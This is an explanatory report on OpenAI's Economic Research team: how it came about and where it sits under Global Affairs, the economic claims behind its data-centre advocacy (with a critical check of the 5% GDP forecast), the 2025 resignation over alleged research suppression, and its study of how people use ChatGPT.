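# OpenAI's economic research team and its role in the company's policy work

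## Origins of the team and its place in the company, to the end of 2024

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, so its mission is partly economic. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned the lab into a large business. It had roughly 4,500 employees by July 2026, according to The Information, a technology news site.

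OpenAI's Economic Research team studies how AI affects growth, firms and jobs. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, who became the company's first chief economist in October 2024, leads the team. It works on questions in which OpenAI has a large stake, such as whether AI will put people out of work and how much growth new data centres bring. Legislators debate the same questions, and OpenAI tries to influence their decisions.

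Global Affairs, the operation under Chris Lehane that handles public policy, government relations and political strategy, does that second job. An OpenAI recruitment page, *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs*, describes its work as building relationships with governments, regulators, civil society groups and academic institutions. The staff relay outside views to the company and explain OpenAI's priorities to people outside it. Part of this work is lobbying, meaning contact with officials to influence law or policy.

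Chief economists are common in large companies, though the job varies. A bank's chief economist mostly forecasts growth and interest rates for clients and traders. Technology companies tend to want someone who can analyze private company data, for example to set prices, design an auction or predict demand. The chief economist usually also speaks for the company in public on economic matters. These two roles can conflict, because the private data that makes the analysis valuable to outsiders also makes it hard for them to check.

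In a 2026 interview, iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, Chatterji said he sought out people who had held such posts before he designed the team. He found their advice valuable but not quite what he needed. When he had asked OpenAI for a job description, OpenAI had told him to write it himself.

### Economics inside the policy research group

OpenAI had people studying the economic effects of AI in its policy research group well before it had a chief economist. In an undated advertisement for one of these posts, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, OpenAI described AGI as "a potential source of economic disruption". The researcher would forecast the effects of advanced systems, run experiments and pilot studies, and evaluate policies to limit the harm. The researcher would also study how OpenAI might adjust the speed, order and pricing of its releases to reduce the risk of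 inequality and concentrated power.

The best-known work from this period is "GPTs are GPTs", a March 2023 paper by the OpenAI researchers Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun in which the first "GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the second for general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention like electricity that spreads through the whole economy.

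The four researchers wanted to know how much of American work such models could affect. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 then rated each task. A task counted as "exposed" if a language model, alone or with further software built on it, could cut the time needed for the task by at least half without loss of quality. The researchers added up the tasks to get each occupation's level of exposure, then used employment figures to convert those levels into shares of the workforce.

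The main estimate in *GPTs are GPTs* was that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected by large language models, and about 19% could see at least half of their tasks affected. News coverage of Chatterji's appointment, such as WhatJobs' *OpenAI Hires Former White House Official as Chief Economist*, still cited these figures as a measure of AI's disruptive potential.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up, not a forecast of job losses. An exposed bookkeeper might lose the job, take on more clients because bookkeeping had become cheaper, or spend the spare hours on something else. The 80% figure uses a low threshold, since it counts every worker with at least a tenth of the job exposed. Neither figure includes a date or an estimate of how many employers would adopt the technology.

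Chatterji has since made similar criticisms of the approach. He told iCapital that the argument about exposure and the job market was "not complex enough", because cheaper output can raise demand for the people who produce it. He also said that O*NET's task lists do not necessarily match how people now work, and that even the researchers who rely on them think economists could do better.

### The handover of October 2024

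By 2024 the economists were a sub-team of AGI Readiness, a group under the policy researcher Miles Brundage that worked on how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. On 22 October OpenAI announced Chatterji's appointment. The next day Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years and that the company was disbanding AGI Readiness. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the group's economists would move to Chatterji and its other staff to various teams.

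Brundage wrote that he was leaving because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much. He added that warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He listed the economic impact of AI among the subjects he wanted to pursue outside the company. OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. Meyer wondered whether losing the economists to Chatterji had been "a final straw", after Brundage had earlier lost other policy work to Lehane and Lehane's colleague Anna Makanju. This was speculation. Brundage did not mention it in his post and did not immediately answer Meyer's request for comment.

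Chatterji inherited a working unit that had already produced a widely cited paper, though Sonali Basak, the host of the iCapital interview, said he had built his team from scratch. He did enlarge the team and reorganise it into three groups, which study the future of work, how businesses adopt AI, and what he calls the AGI economy. The third group takes on questions that the usual economic tools do not fit.

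OpenAI (2024) announced that Chatterji would lead research into AI's influence on growth and job creation, including "the global economic impacts of building AI infrastructure", longer-term trends in the labour market, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. It hoped the findings would help policymakers, academics and organisations "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and prepare for the challenges. It also gave the work a commercial purpose, to help the company serve its developers and help businesses of all sizes "grow and compete". The research was therefore meant for both officials and customers from the start, and OpenAI mentioned no conflict between the two.

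The announcement led with benefits, whereas the earlier advertisement for the policy research post had led with disruption. Some of this change is due to the difference between a press release and a job posting, but a later posting shows a similar shift. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025) called the team the company's "central hub for understanding and communicating the economic implications" of AI, with the task of shaping both internal strategy and the wider conversation about AI and economic growth. It still asked for research on employment and wages, but no longer included the questions about slowing or reordering OpenAI's own releases.

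OpenAI's economists had some involvement in policy before Chatterji came. The earlier researcher was supposed to work with the company's public policy staff and help draft proposals meant to soften the damage AI might do. The new brief gave more room to growth and investment.

### Two careers

Chatterji's career helps explain the mention of infrastructure. He was a professor of business and public policy at Duke University and had been a senior economist on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Under President Biden he was chief economist of the Commerce Department and acting deputy director of the National Economic Council. He also coordinated the White House's work on the CHIPS and Science Act, the $52 billion programme to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States.

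In that last post, he learned a kind of economics he had not studied as a graduate student. He told iCapital that he had thought of technology as the work of entrepreneurs and capital markets. By his second spell in government, officials in both parties had come to believe some technologies were so important to national security, or needed so much capital, that they required "a new playbook". He judges such programmes by whether they survive a change of administration and whether they leave the country with more capacity to produce.

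This experience was clearly useful to an AI company that wanted government help with power plants and data centres. Eight days after the announcement, Lehane told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that the country would need about 50 gigawatts of power for AI computing by 2030, more than any one company could provide. He proposed special economic zones where new energy projects would get faster approval. From November, OpenAI put such ideas into a series of infrastructure documents. Chatterji's expertise closely matched the needs of this campaign, though that doesn't prove the company hired him to support it.

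Lehane worked in the Clinton White House in the 1990s, where he helped defend the president against investigators, and later ran policy and communications for the home-rental company Airbnb while it was fighting local housing regulators. According to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, he joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. By August he had replaced Makanju as head of global policy, and he later became chief global affairs officer. A friend and former colleague told Lapowsky that Lehane tries to establish "good facts" about OpenAI's effect on the world. Lapowsky's example is the company's data centre programme, which let OpenAI present itself as a creator of jobs.

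Lehane also helped bring Chatterji to OpenAI. Liz Bourgeois, a company spokesperson, told Lapowsky in 2026 that Lehane had pushed for the hire. She was defending the team's "rigorous analysis" and offered this as evidence that he takes research seriously. It may be, but it also means that the head of OpenAI's political operation helped choose the person who would run its economic research.

### Where the team sits

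In December 2025, WIRED said that Chatterji reports to Lehane, in an article about departures from the team, including that of the researcher Tom Cunningham. This is the most direct statement about the reporting line. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeated it but attributed it to WIRED, so it is not independent evidence. OpenAI's announcement of Chatterji's appointment does not say whom he reports to.

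OpenAI's job postings fit WIRED's account. The company listed its senior economist post, advertised in July 2025, under Global Affairs. It also listed Global Affairs as the department in *Data Scientist*, an undated posting for a role on the Economic Research team with a secondary reporting line to a group called Ideas & Insights. The data scientist would work with economists and an editorial team, and would "proactively flag trends and notable developments in ChatGPT usage for use with policy audiences".

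Other OpenAI pages suggest different places for the team within the company. OpenAI's *Economist*, another undated posting for the same team that was online in July 2026, lists the department as Finance. In November 2026, the website menu on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* news page listed Economic Research under Research, next to the index of technical papers. Yet OpenAI had filed both the 2024 appointment and a major jobs report, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), under Global Affairs.

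Some of these labels are better evidence of the team's position than others. News categories and website menus help readers find things, and a company can list its economists under Research without changing who they report to. The department on a job posting is probably closer to the real structure, so the Finance label is the best sign that the team, or part of it, had moved by mid-2026. Even department labels can be unreliable, though. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, a posting for a small internal think tank, listed the department as Global Affairs but asked the manager to coordinate with Global Affairs, as if it were a separate team.

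Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, still described Lehane as head of policy on 2 November 2026. A day later OpenAI named Jill Hazelbaker, until then president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer from early December. She took over communications, which Lehane had run on an interim basis since January, and reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. Forlini's article does not mention the economists. Chatterji's reporting line to Lehane is therefore well supported for 2025 and likely for late 2024, given Lehane's part in the hiring, but unconfirmed for December 2026.

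## Growth forecasts and the campaign for data centres, from November 2024

OpenAI was using economic figures to argue for data centres before it had a chief economist. Its study *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) dates from September, a month before the company announced Chatterji's appointment to the post. OpenAI worked with unnamed outside experts to estimate what a 5-gigawatt data centre would bring to each of 12 states. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that OpenAI showed the study to the White House.

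The study explains its method, an input-output model that traces how spending in one industry becomes income in others, so it is easier to check than most of what followed. Building the imagined $100 billion campus would add between $5.6 billion (in West Virginia) and $7.1 billion (in Texas) to the state's GDP, and running it would add about $16 billion to $20 billion a year. The construction figure is small because the calculation left out computers, networking equipment and software. The operating figure depends on an assumed $40 billion of annual revenue per campus, which OpenAI attributed to unpublished "internal analysis" with no named authors or method.

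OpenAI called its totals "intentionally low" because they also left out new power plants and chip factories. But input-output models tend to produce overestimates, since they are usually built on the assumption that the workers and materials would otherwise have stood idle.

The *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, which OpenAI (2024) released on 13 November, dropped the state-by-state numbers. It promised tens of thousands of jobs and growth in GDP, but didn't say how much growth. Nobody signed it, though Lehane explained its proposals in public, as DatacenterDynamics reported. It made five requests:

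- "AI Economic Zones", the fast-approval areas that Lehane had proposed in October
- a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines
- government promises to buy energy, so that private investors would finance power projects
- an AI compact among the countries of the Western Hemisphere
- use of the Navy's experience with small nuclear reactors

The blueprint does not mention Chatterji or his team.

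### The productivity note and the Washington Workshop

OpenAI (2025) credited *Unlocking Economic Opportunity*, a note of 22 July 2025, to Chatterji and the Economic Research team, and published the announcement under Global Affairs. The note was about people using ChatGPT at work, not data centres, and the announcement contained no specific request to government.

Much of the evidence was about usage and time saved. The announcement said ChatGPT saved teachers nearly six hours a week and state employees in Pennsylvania 95 minutes a day. Such savings are hard to translate into economic growth, because an hour saved raises output only if the worker uses it productively. The two documents also applied the same usage figure to different groups. The note's introduction, reproduced in a blog post titled *OpenAI Says Legal Services; Consulting; And Government Services Are Seeing Productivity Gains*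 (2025), said that 28% of employed US adults used ChatGPT at work. In the announcement, the 28% was a share of only those employed adults who had ever used ChatGPT.

The note was fairly cautious about AI's eventual effect on productivity, calling its exact scale "uncertain" and saying economists had "wide-ranging estimates". The announcement was more optimistic, saying that "even at the lower end, AI will expand the economic pie". In August OpenAI followed up with a California version, *Unlocking Economic Opportunity in the Golden State* (2025), about productivity and new businesses in the state.

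The July announcement also introduced the OpenAI Workshop in Washington, DC, a space for training sessions, demonstrations and other events for "key economic stakeholders". It was to host a 12-month collaboration between Chatterji and two outside economists: Jason Furman of Harvard, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The three would develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs, and assess its impact on productivity and the workforce.

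Furman and Strain were promising partners because they have their own reputations and employers and come from different political camps. But OpenAI did not say whether it would pay them, what data they would get or who would decide on publication. The 12 months ended in July 2026, and by December the three appear to have published no joint agenda, set of metrics or paper. The collaboration may have produced private advice or work still in progress, but outsiders have little to judge it by.

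### The letter to the White House

By September 2025 OpenAI was basing its case for data centres mainly on competition with China over electricity. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), its second unsigned blueprint, noted that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. OpenAI asked the federal government to guarantee loans to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to give AI projects priority access to scarce equipment such as transformers. It also endorsed the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten environmental reviews. The blueprint predicted hundreds of thousands of permanent jobs but still gave no GDP figure. It attributed some numbers on future transmission needs partly to internal analysis.

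The GDP figure came a month later. On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked companies what regulations stood in the way of AI. OpenAI gave the letter to Axios' *OpenAI sees chance to reindustrialize U.S* (2025) before anyone else. Lehane made two economic claims near the top:

- An initial $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could bring "more than 5% in additional GDP growth" over three years. Lehane attributed this to an internal analysis.
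- OpenAI's own building plans for the next five years would need about 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. This came from a study that OpenAI had commissioned, from a firm or researchers whom Lehane did not name.

Lehane signed the letter alone and did not mention the Economic Research team. The team may have produced the 5% figure, since it employed the company's economists, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The team's clearest link to policy work that month concerns jobs. When Global Affairs released a Workforce Blueprint in October, Chatterji wrote about it in OpenAI's *AI at Work*, in its newsletter. He argued that the truth lay between mass job losses and an imminent productivity boom.

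The letter's main request was a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW the country added in 2024. Lehane also wanted Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to cover chip suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres. He asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials. He proposed faster permit reviews under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, with AI doing some of the reviewing.

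Some requests had little to do with construction. For example, Lehane suggested that companies that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, should get protection from state laws on the safety of advanced models.

Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the letter when she wrote to OpenAI about its finances. She was concerned that the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees" for the AI industry.

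OpenAI broadened the 20% claim in a companion post, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025). It wrote that the country would need 20% of its skilled trades workforce to support new data centres and energy infrastructure, whereas Lehane had applied the figure only to certain trades and to OpenAI's own projects.

Both versions present the demand for workers as an opportunity, and it is one for electricians looking for better pay. But if one company needs a fifth of the country's specialised electricians, other builders will have to pay more or wait, at least until more electricians are trained. Axios raised a similar worry about energy and capital, citing Bloomberg figures that showed spending on factory construction fell 2.5% in 2025 while spending on data centres rose almost 18%.

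### What the 5% would take

US GDP was about $30 trillion a year when Lehane wrote, so a trillion dollars is about 3.3% of one year's output, or 1.1% a year if companies spend it evenly over three years.

However, GDP counts only what a country produces, so imported equipment adds nothing to it directly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the cost of a 1 GW data centre campus at about $41 billion, with roughly two-thirds going to computing equipment, most of which comes from abroad. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumed that imports make up 75% of data centre investment. On that assumption, only $250 billion of the $1 trillion is American output, or about 0.3% of GDP a year.

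How much more OpenAI needs depends on what "5%" means. The most natural meaning is that GDP would be 5% higher after three years than it would have been without the investment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* took it that way. But an analyst could also reach 5% by adding up the extra output in each year, for example 1%, 1.5% and 2.5%. This is a much weaker claim, because GDP in the third year would be only 2.5% higher.

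The table shows the figures under both meanings, with GDP at $30 trillion. A multiplier is the extra GDP that results from each dollar of spending. The last column assumes instead that each dollar spent in the US adds exactly one dollar to GDP, and that higher productivity accounts for the rest.

| Meaning of "5%" | Extra output | Multiplier on all spending | Multiplier on US spending, with 75% imported | Extra productivity growth needed |
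|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP is 5% higher in year three | $1.5 trillion in that year | 4.5 | 18 | about 1.6 points a year |
| Yearly effects add up to 5% | $1.5 trillion over three years | 1.5 | 6 | about 0.7 points a year |

The import share is uncertain, but it would have to be far lower for the larger claim to be plausible. Applying Furman's import rates for computers and construction to Van Nieuwerburgh's cost breakdown gives an import share of about 63%, and multipliers on US spending of about 12 and 4. Even 4 is very high, since economists disagree about whether the multiplier on government spending is above or below one.

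Construction spending can't plausibly produce a 5% rise in GDP, so the forecast must depend mostly on what people do with the computing power. According to the July note, US labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, a percentage point slower than in the boom of the late 1990s. The forecast would require an extra 1.6 points of productivity growth a year, which would double the 2010s rate and exceed the gap between the two periods. That growth would also have to come from the first trillion dollars of investment alone, about a tenth of the $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US to invest by 2032.

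Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity are mostly lower. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarises the economist Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years. It also describes a middle estimate by Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group. They think AI could affect roughly 10% of GDP in the short run and cut labour costs there by about 25%, which would save at most 2.5% of GDP even if all the savings came at once. Both estimates assume weaker tools than those of late 2026, so they may be too low. The sum-of-years version of OpenAI's claim, at 0.7 points a year, is optimistic but not absurd.

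The 2025 analysis can also be compared with OpenAI's own earlier study, in which ten of the hypothetical campuses would cost $1 trillion. At full operation, they would add $160 billion to $200 billion a year to the GDP of their host states, or about 0.5% to 0.7% of national GDP. Construction would add a total of about 0.2% of one year's GDP. These estimates exclude gains to businesses that use AI and spending that reached other states. The 2025 analysis may well include both, which would explain some of the difference, but OpenAI has not published it.

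The forecast also estimated how $1 trillion of investment would affect GDP, not how the tax credit it was used to support would. Companies were going to build many of these data centres anyway. Van Nieuwerburgh found that capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and that they expected to spend over $800 billion in 2026. To judge the credit, OSTP needed to know how much extra investment it would cause and how much it would cost the Treasury, but Lehane provided neither figure.

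### Furman's estimate

In November 2026, a year after the letter, Furman published an estimate of the boom's effect on the economy so far. It appeared in a personal post, separate from his collaboration with Chatterji. He used FRB/US, a large model of the economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting, to compare the actual economy with a simulated one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

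By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment. Furman found that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and that the buildout and the accompanying stock market boom together had raised GDP by about 0.6%. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when demand grows too fast, which holds back housing and other investment. The economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, called the piece "a must read" for anyone who wants to account for such side effects.

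Furman had earlier found that investment in information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That result depended heavily on his method, which counted the investment without subtracting imports. He said at the time that the economy would still have grown without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

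Furman's 0.3% and OpenAI's 5% are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not show how wrong OpenAI was. OpenAI's forecast covered three years, which had not ended, while Furman estimated an effect up to one particular quarter. Furman also left out any productivity gains from AI, which OpenAI's forecast almost certainly depends on. His figure also comes from a model, which he called "just one model, not the definitive truth", because nobody can observe the 2026 economy without data centres.

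The comparison does hold for the amount of spending. The letter's trillion dollars, spread over three years, is about 1.1% of GDP a year, close to the 1.3% that Furman used in his model. His result therefore suggests that the spending itself would raise GDP by roughly 0.3%, and that nearly all of the 5% would have to come from somewhere else. Furman also estimated that the effect would be about 0.7% by the end of 2028, roughly three years after the letter, even if data centre investment kept growing by another half a percent of GDP each year.

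Furman thought there were small signs of the missing productivity gains by late 2026, but called them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged the effect on national productivity to be small so far. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predated generative AI. General-purpose technologies often take years to show up in productivity statistics, so this is weak evidence about the long run, but stronger evidence against a large gain within three years.

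### From national growth to electricity bills

During 2026 OpenAI relied less on growth forecasts and more on promises to the places where it builds. In January, *Stargate Community* (2026) said that the campuses of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, should benefit the communities around them. That month the company also committed to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres require. In the spring, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) cited rising demand for AI to justify further expansion, and announced that OpenAI had already passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW.

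By autumn, political opinion had turned against data centres. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign that backed curbs on data centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI projects. Two days later, OpenAI announced a National Community Compact, a set of commitments to host communities, and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of proposed rules for large data centre sites. In *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, Moon (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had been working on the pledges before the vote. This is plausible, since the main pledge was ten months old.

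Deutscher (2026) set out the terms in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI repeated its January promise on electricity and added financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project. It will cut its power use when the grid is under strain, as it had offered in *Electrons Are Destiny*. It will not ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, though it will still seek narrower protection for trade secrets and security information. Before construction starts, it will publish its plans, noise projections and the number of jobs it expects. It will also publish an agreement for each site, with annual updates.

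OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of this compulsory for everyone. The policy paper calls for limits on non-disclosure agreements, a requirement that developers cover their electricity costs, and incentives to use less power at peak times. These rules would cost OpenAI little beyond what it has already promised. They might not cost its competitors much either. Deutscher noted that Anthropic had made a similar commitment on electricity in February and that Google had done so for a new site in Wyoming.

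OpenAI's announcement, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, opens with cheaper AI and the right of communities to have a say, whereas Lehane's letter opened with national growth. The new argument is easier to check, because residents can see their electricity bills but not an internal analysis. It also makes a smaller claim, that a data centre will not make local people worse off.

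The promise on power is limited, however, to future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reported that in August the company had signed a 20-year lease on a 10 GW campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate. Read literally, the November pledge does not cover that site. Ohio residents may still avoid the cost, because SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the campus, but that would depend on SB Energy's arrangements rather than OpenAI's promise.

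## The 2025 resignation and the dispute over independence

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's Economic Research team in September 2025, a month before Lehane sent his growth forecast to the White House. Cunningham's CV lists work at OpenAI from 2023, first in data science and then in economic research, followed by a job at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. His METR staff profile confirms that he worked on the team.

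His reasons for leaving are less certain, because the public account of them is second-hand. WIRED broke the story in December, relying partly on anonymous sources, and other outlets repeated it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham had become frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he reportedly described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo gave a stronger version, in which he wrote that the team was already more or less working as an advocacy arm, and it is unclear without the full message which he meant.

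The sources also told WIRED that at least one other person had recently left the team. Both outlets linked this departure to the dispute in their opening lines, but eWeek's fuller account gives no reason for it. Zoë Hitzig, who had written a paper with Cunningham and Chatterji, resigned in February 2026 over a different issue, advertisements in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported.

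The most serious allegation, made anonymously, is that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing research on harms like job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek names no study that the company blocked, so outsiders cannot check the allegation. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint about limits on publication under his own name in 2024, but that was before Chatterji took over the economists.

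Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that WIRED saw. According to eWeek, which quoted the message, Kwon did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but he wrote that the company is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that others therefore expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". He seems to have meant that OpenAI should build solutions as well as describe problems.

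This is a reasonable view for the maker of a technology to hold, but a lot depends on when OpenAI publishes its findings, and Kwon's words are compatible with two policies. OpenAI could publish a finding about job losses immediately, along with a proposal to help the workers. Or it could hold the finding back until it had a proposal, in which case officials would learn about the problem late.

OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. The expansion does not answer the allegation, because a bigger team can still withhold findings. The claim about studying disruption is easier to check, and the team's AI Jobs Transition Framework, published in 2026, includes some unwelcome figures.

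### "How People Use ChatGPT"

The team published its best-known paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), on 15 September 2025, the month Cunningham left. The paper describes the chatbot's growth and use from its launch to July 2025. David Deming, a Harvard labour economist, was one of the seven co-authors. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that Deming was presenting his own research at OpenAI's offices when Chatterji proposed a joint study of the company's internal data.

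Chatterji discussed the paper with Deming at a company event the next day, and OpenAI posted the transcript as *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025). He praised "the freedom to actually publish this kind of work" and said he planned to submit the paper to a journal. He also thanked Cunningham by name.

The researchers had a far larger sample than most economists could get. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, they drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. Logged-in adults on consumer plans sent the messages between May 2024 and July 2025.

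GPT-5 sorted each message by topic, by the user's purpose and by whether it concerned work, with up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher read the messages. The researchers compared the model's labels with human judgments on a separate, public set of chatbot conversations. To study occupations, they used a data clean room, a controlled environment where researchers can combine sensitive datasets but take out only aggregate results. They left out groups too small to protect their members' privacy.

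Chatterji and colleagues found that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and programming was a small share. OpenAI added in its announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, that among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names had risen from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

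The researchers also divided messages by purpose. About 49% were "asking", in which the user wants information or advice, and 40% were "doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. The other 11% were "expressing", such as personal reflection and play. The researchers concluded from this that ChatGPT creates economic value mainly by helping people make decisions.

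The paper shows that the team could publish detailed findings from private data, including some that were commercially awkward. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to businesses as a productivity tool, yet the share of consumer messages about work had fallen from 47% to under 30%. The paper did not measure employment or wages, so it does not test the allegation about job losses.

### How the research is supposed to help

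A theory of change is an account of how an activity is supposed to lead to the result it aims at. The team set out most of one in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a 2026 post on its newsletter. The reasoning has three steps:

1. OpenAI can see how people use AI almost as it happens, so its economists can measure changes early. Traditional measurement tools have trouble keeping up, because each new model brings new uses.
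2. The team interprets the data and shares what it learns with officials, researchers and the public.
3. Workers, businesses and governments use this information to respond, which eases the transition to an economy with much more AI.

The first step is the most convincing. Deming said at the September event that his 2024 survey had found that 35–40% of people used AI, and that others had told him the figure was too high. Company records can help settle such disagreements. They also show what people use the chatbot for, which survey respondents may not remember accurately.

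However, usage data does not measure economic effects. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a draft he posted soon after leaving OpenAI, Cunningham (2025) sorted the evidence on AI into five types: what models can do, how much they raise productivity, who adopts them, what people use them for, and what happens to hiring and wages. He put "How People Use ChatGPT" in the fourth group. To study hiring and wages, economists would have to link usage to employment records or something similar. Deming and Chatterji both said they wanted to do further work on effects outside the chatbot.

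Cunningham also thought economists had plenty of projects collecting data but too few theories and forecasts. He compared this to collecting COVID samples without working out how epidemics spread. He knew of only two very concrete forecasts of the economic effects of AGI, and in both, wages rise at first and then collapse.

A company trying to build AGI would be a natural place to make such forecasts, though publishing one that predicted a collapse in wages would cause it political trouble. Cunningham's post shows what he thought was missing from the field at about the time he left, but in it he did not mention his resignation or accuse OpenAI of blocking this kind of work.

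The second step works only if the team can share bad news as readily as good news. The team wrote that its role is to "proactively measure and inform, but not overclaim". That promise not to exaggerate doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI leaves things out. The main advantage of private data is early warning, and OpenAI would lose much of it by waiting for a solution before publishing a problem.

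There is less evidence for the third step. The team mentions working with the US Department of Labor and the World Bank, but does not name a decision that its research improved. The effect of research on policy is hard to trace, so this isn't strong evidence that the research had no effect. Still, officials can understand a problem and lack the money or the votes to fix it.

### The rival account

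Cunningham's reported complaint suggests a different explanation of the same work, in which OpenAI's exclusive data attract respected economists, whose reputations make the findings more credible. The findings then get the attention of journalists and officials, which OpenAI can use to argue for things it wants, such as data centres or lighter regulation.

None of this requires anyone to falsify numbers. Accurate research would be most useful to the company, since errors would damage its credibility. The quality of "How People Use ChatGPT" is therefore poor evidence for either account. The two accounts differ mainly in their predictions about findings that would help the public but hurt OpenAI.

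There is some evidence that OpenAI used the paper for advocacy. In the announcement, OpenAI cited the spread of ChatGPT to support its view that access to AI should be "a basic right". The paper shows that many people use ChatGPT, but that doesn't establish a right to it. Chatterji said readers could find the paper on the Global Affairs blog, and he reported to Lehane that year, according to WIRED. Chatterji and colleagues also thanked Kwon, the company's chief strategist, for help and comments. Such thanks are normal and don't mean Kwon changed the findings, but they suggest he had some involvement before publication.

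Selective publication could mislead readers even if every paper were correct. If half of a team's studies found benefits and half found harms, and the company released all of the first group but only one in five of the second, five out of six published studies would report benefits. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many studies the team had started and what happened to the unpublished ones.

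A company can also shape a study's conclusions by choosing which data to study. "How People Use ChatGPT" covered only consumer plans and left out business plans and the API, which lets companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Companies are more likely to automate whole tasks with these products than with the consumer chatbot. Chatterji acknowledged the problem at the September event, saying he was sure the share of work use would be "very different" in the business and API data.

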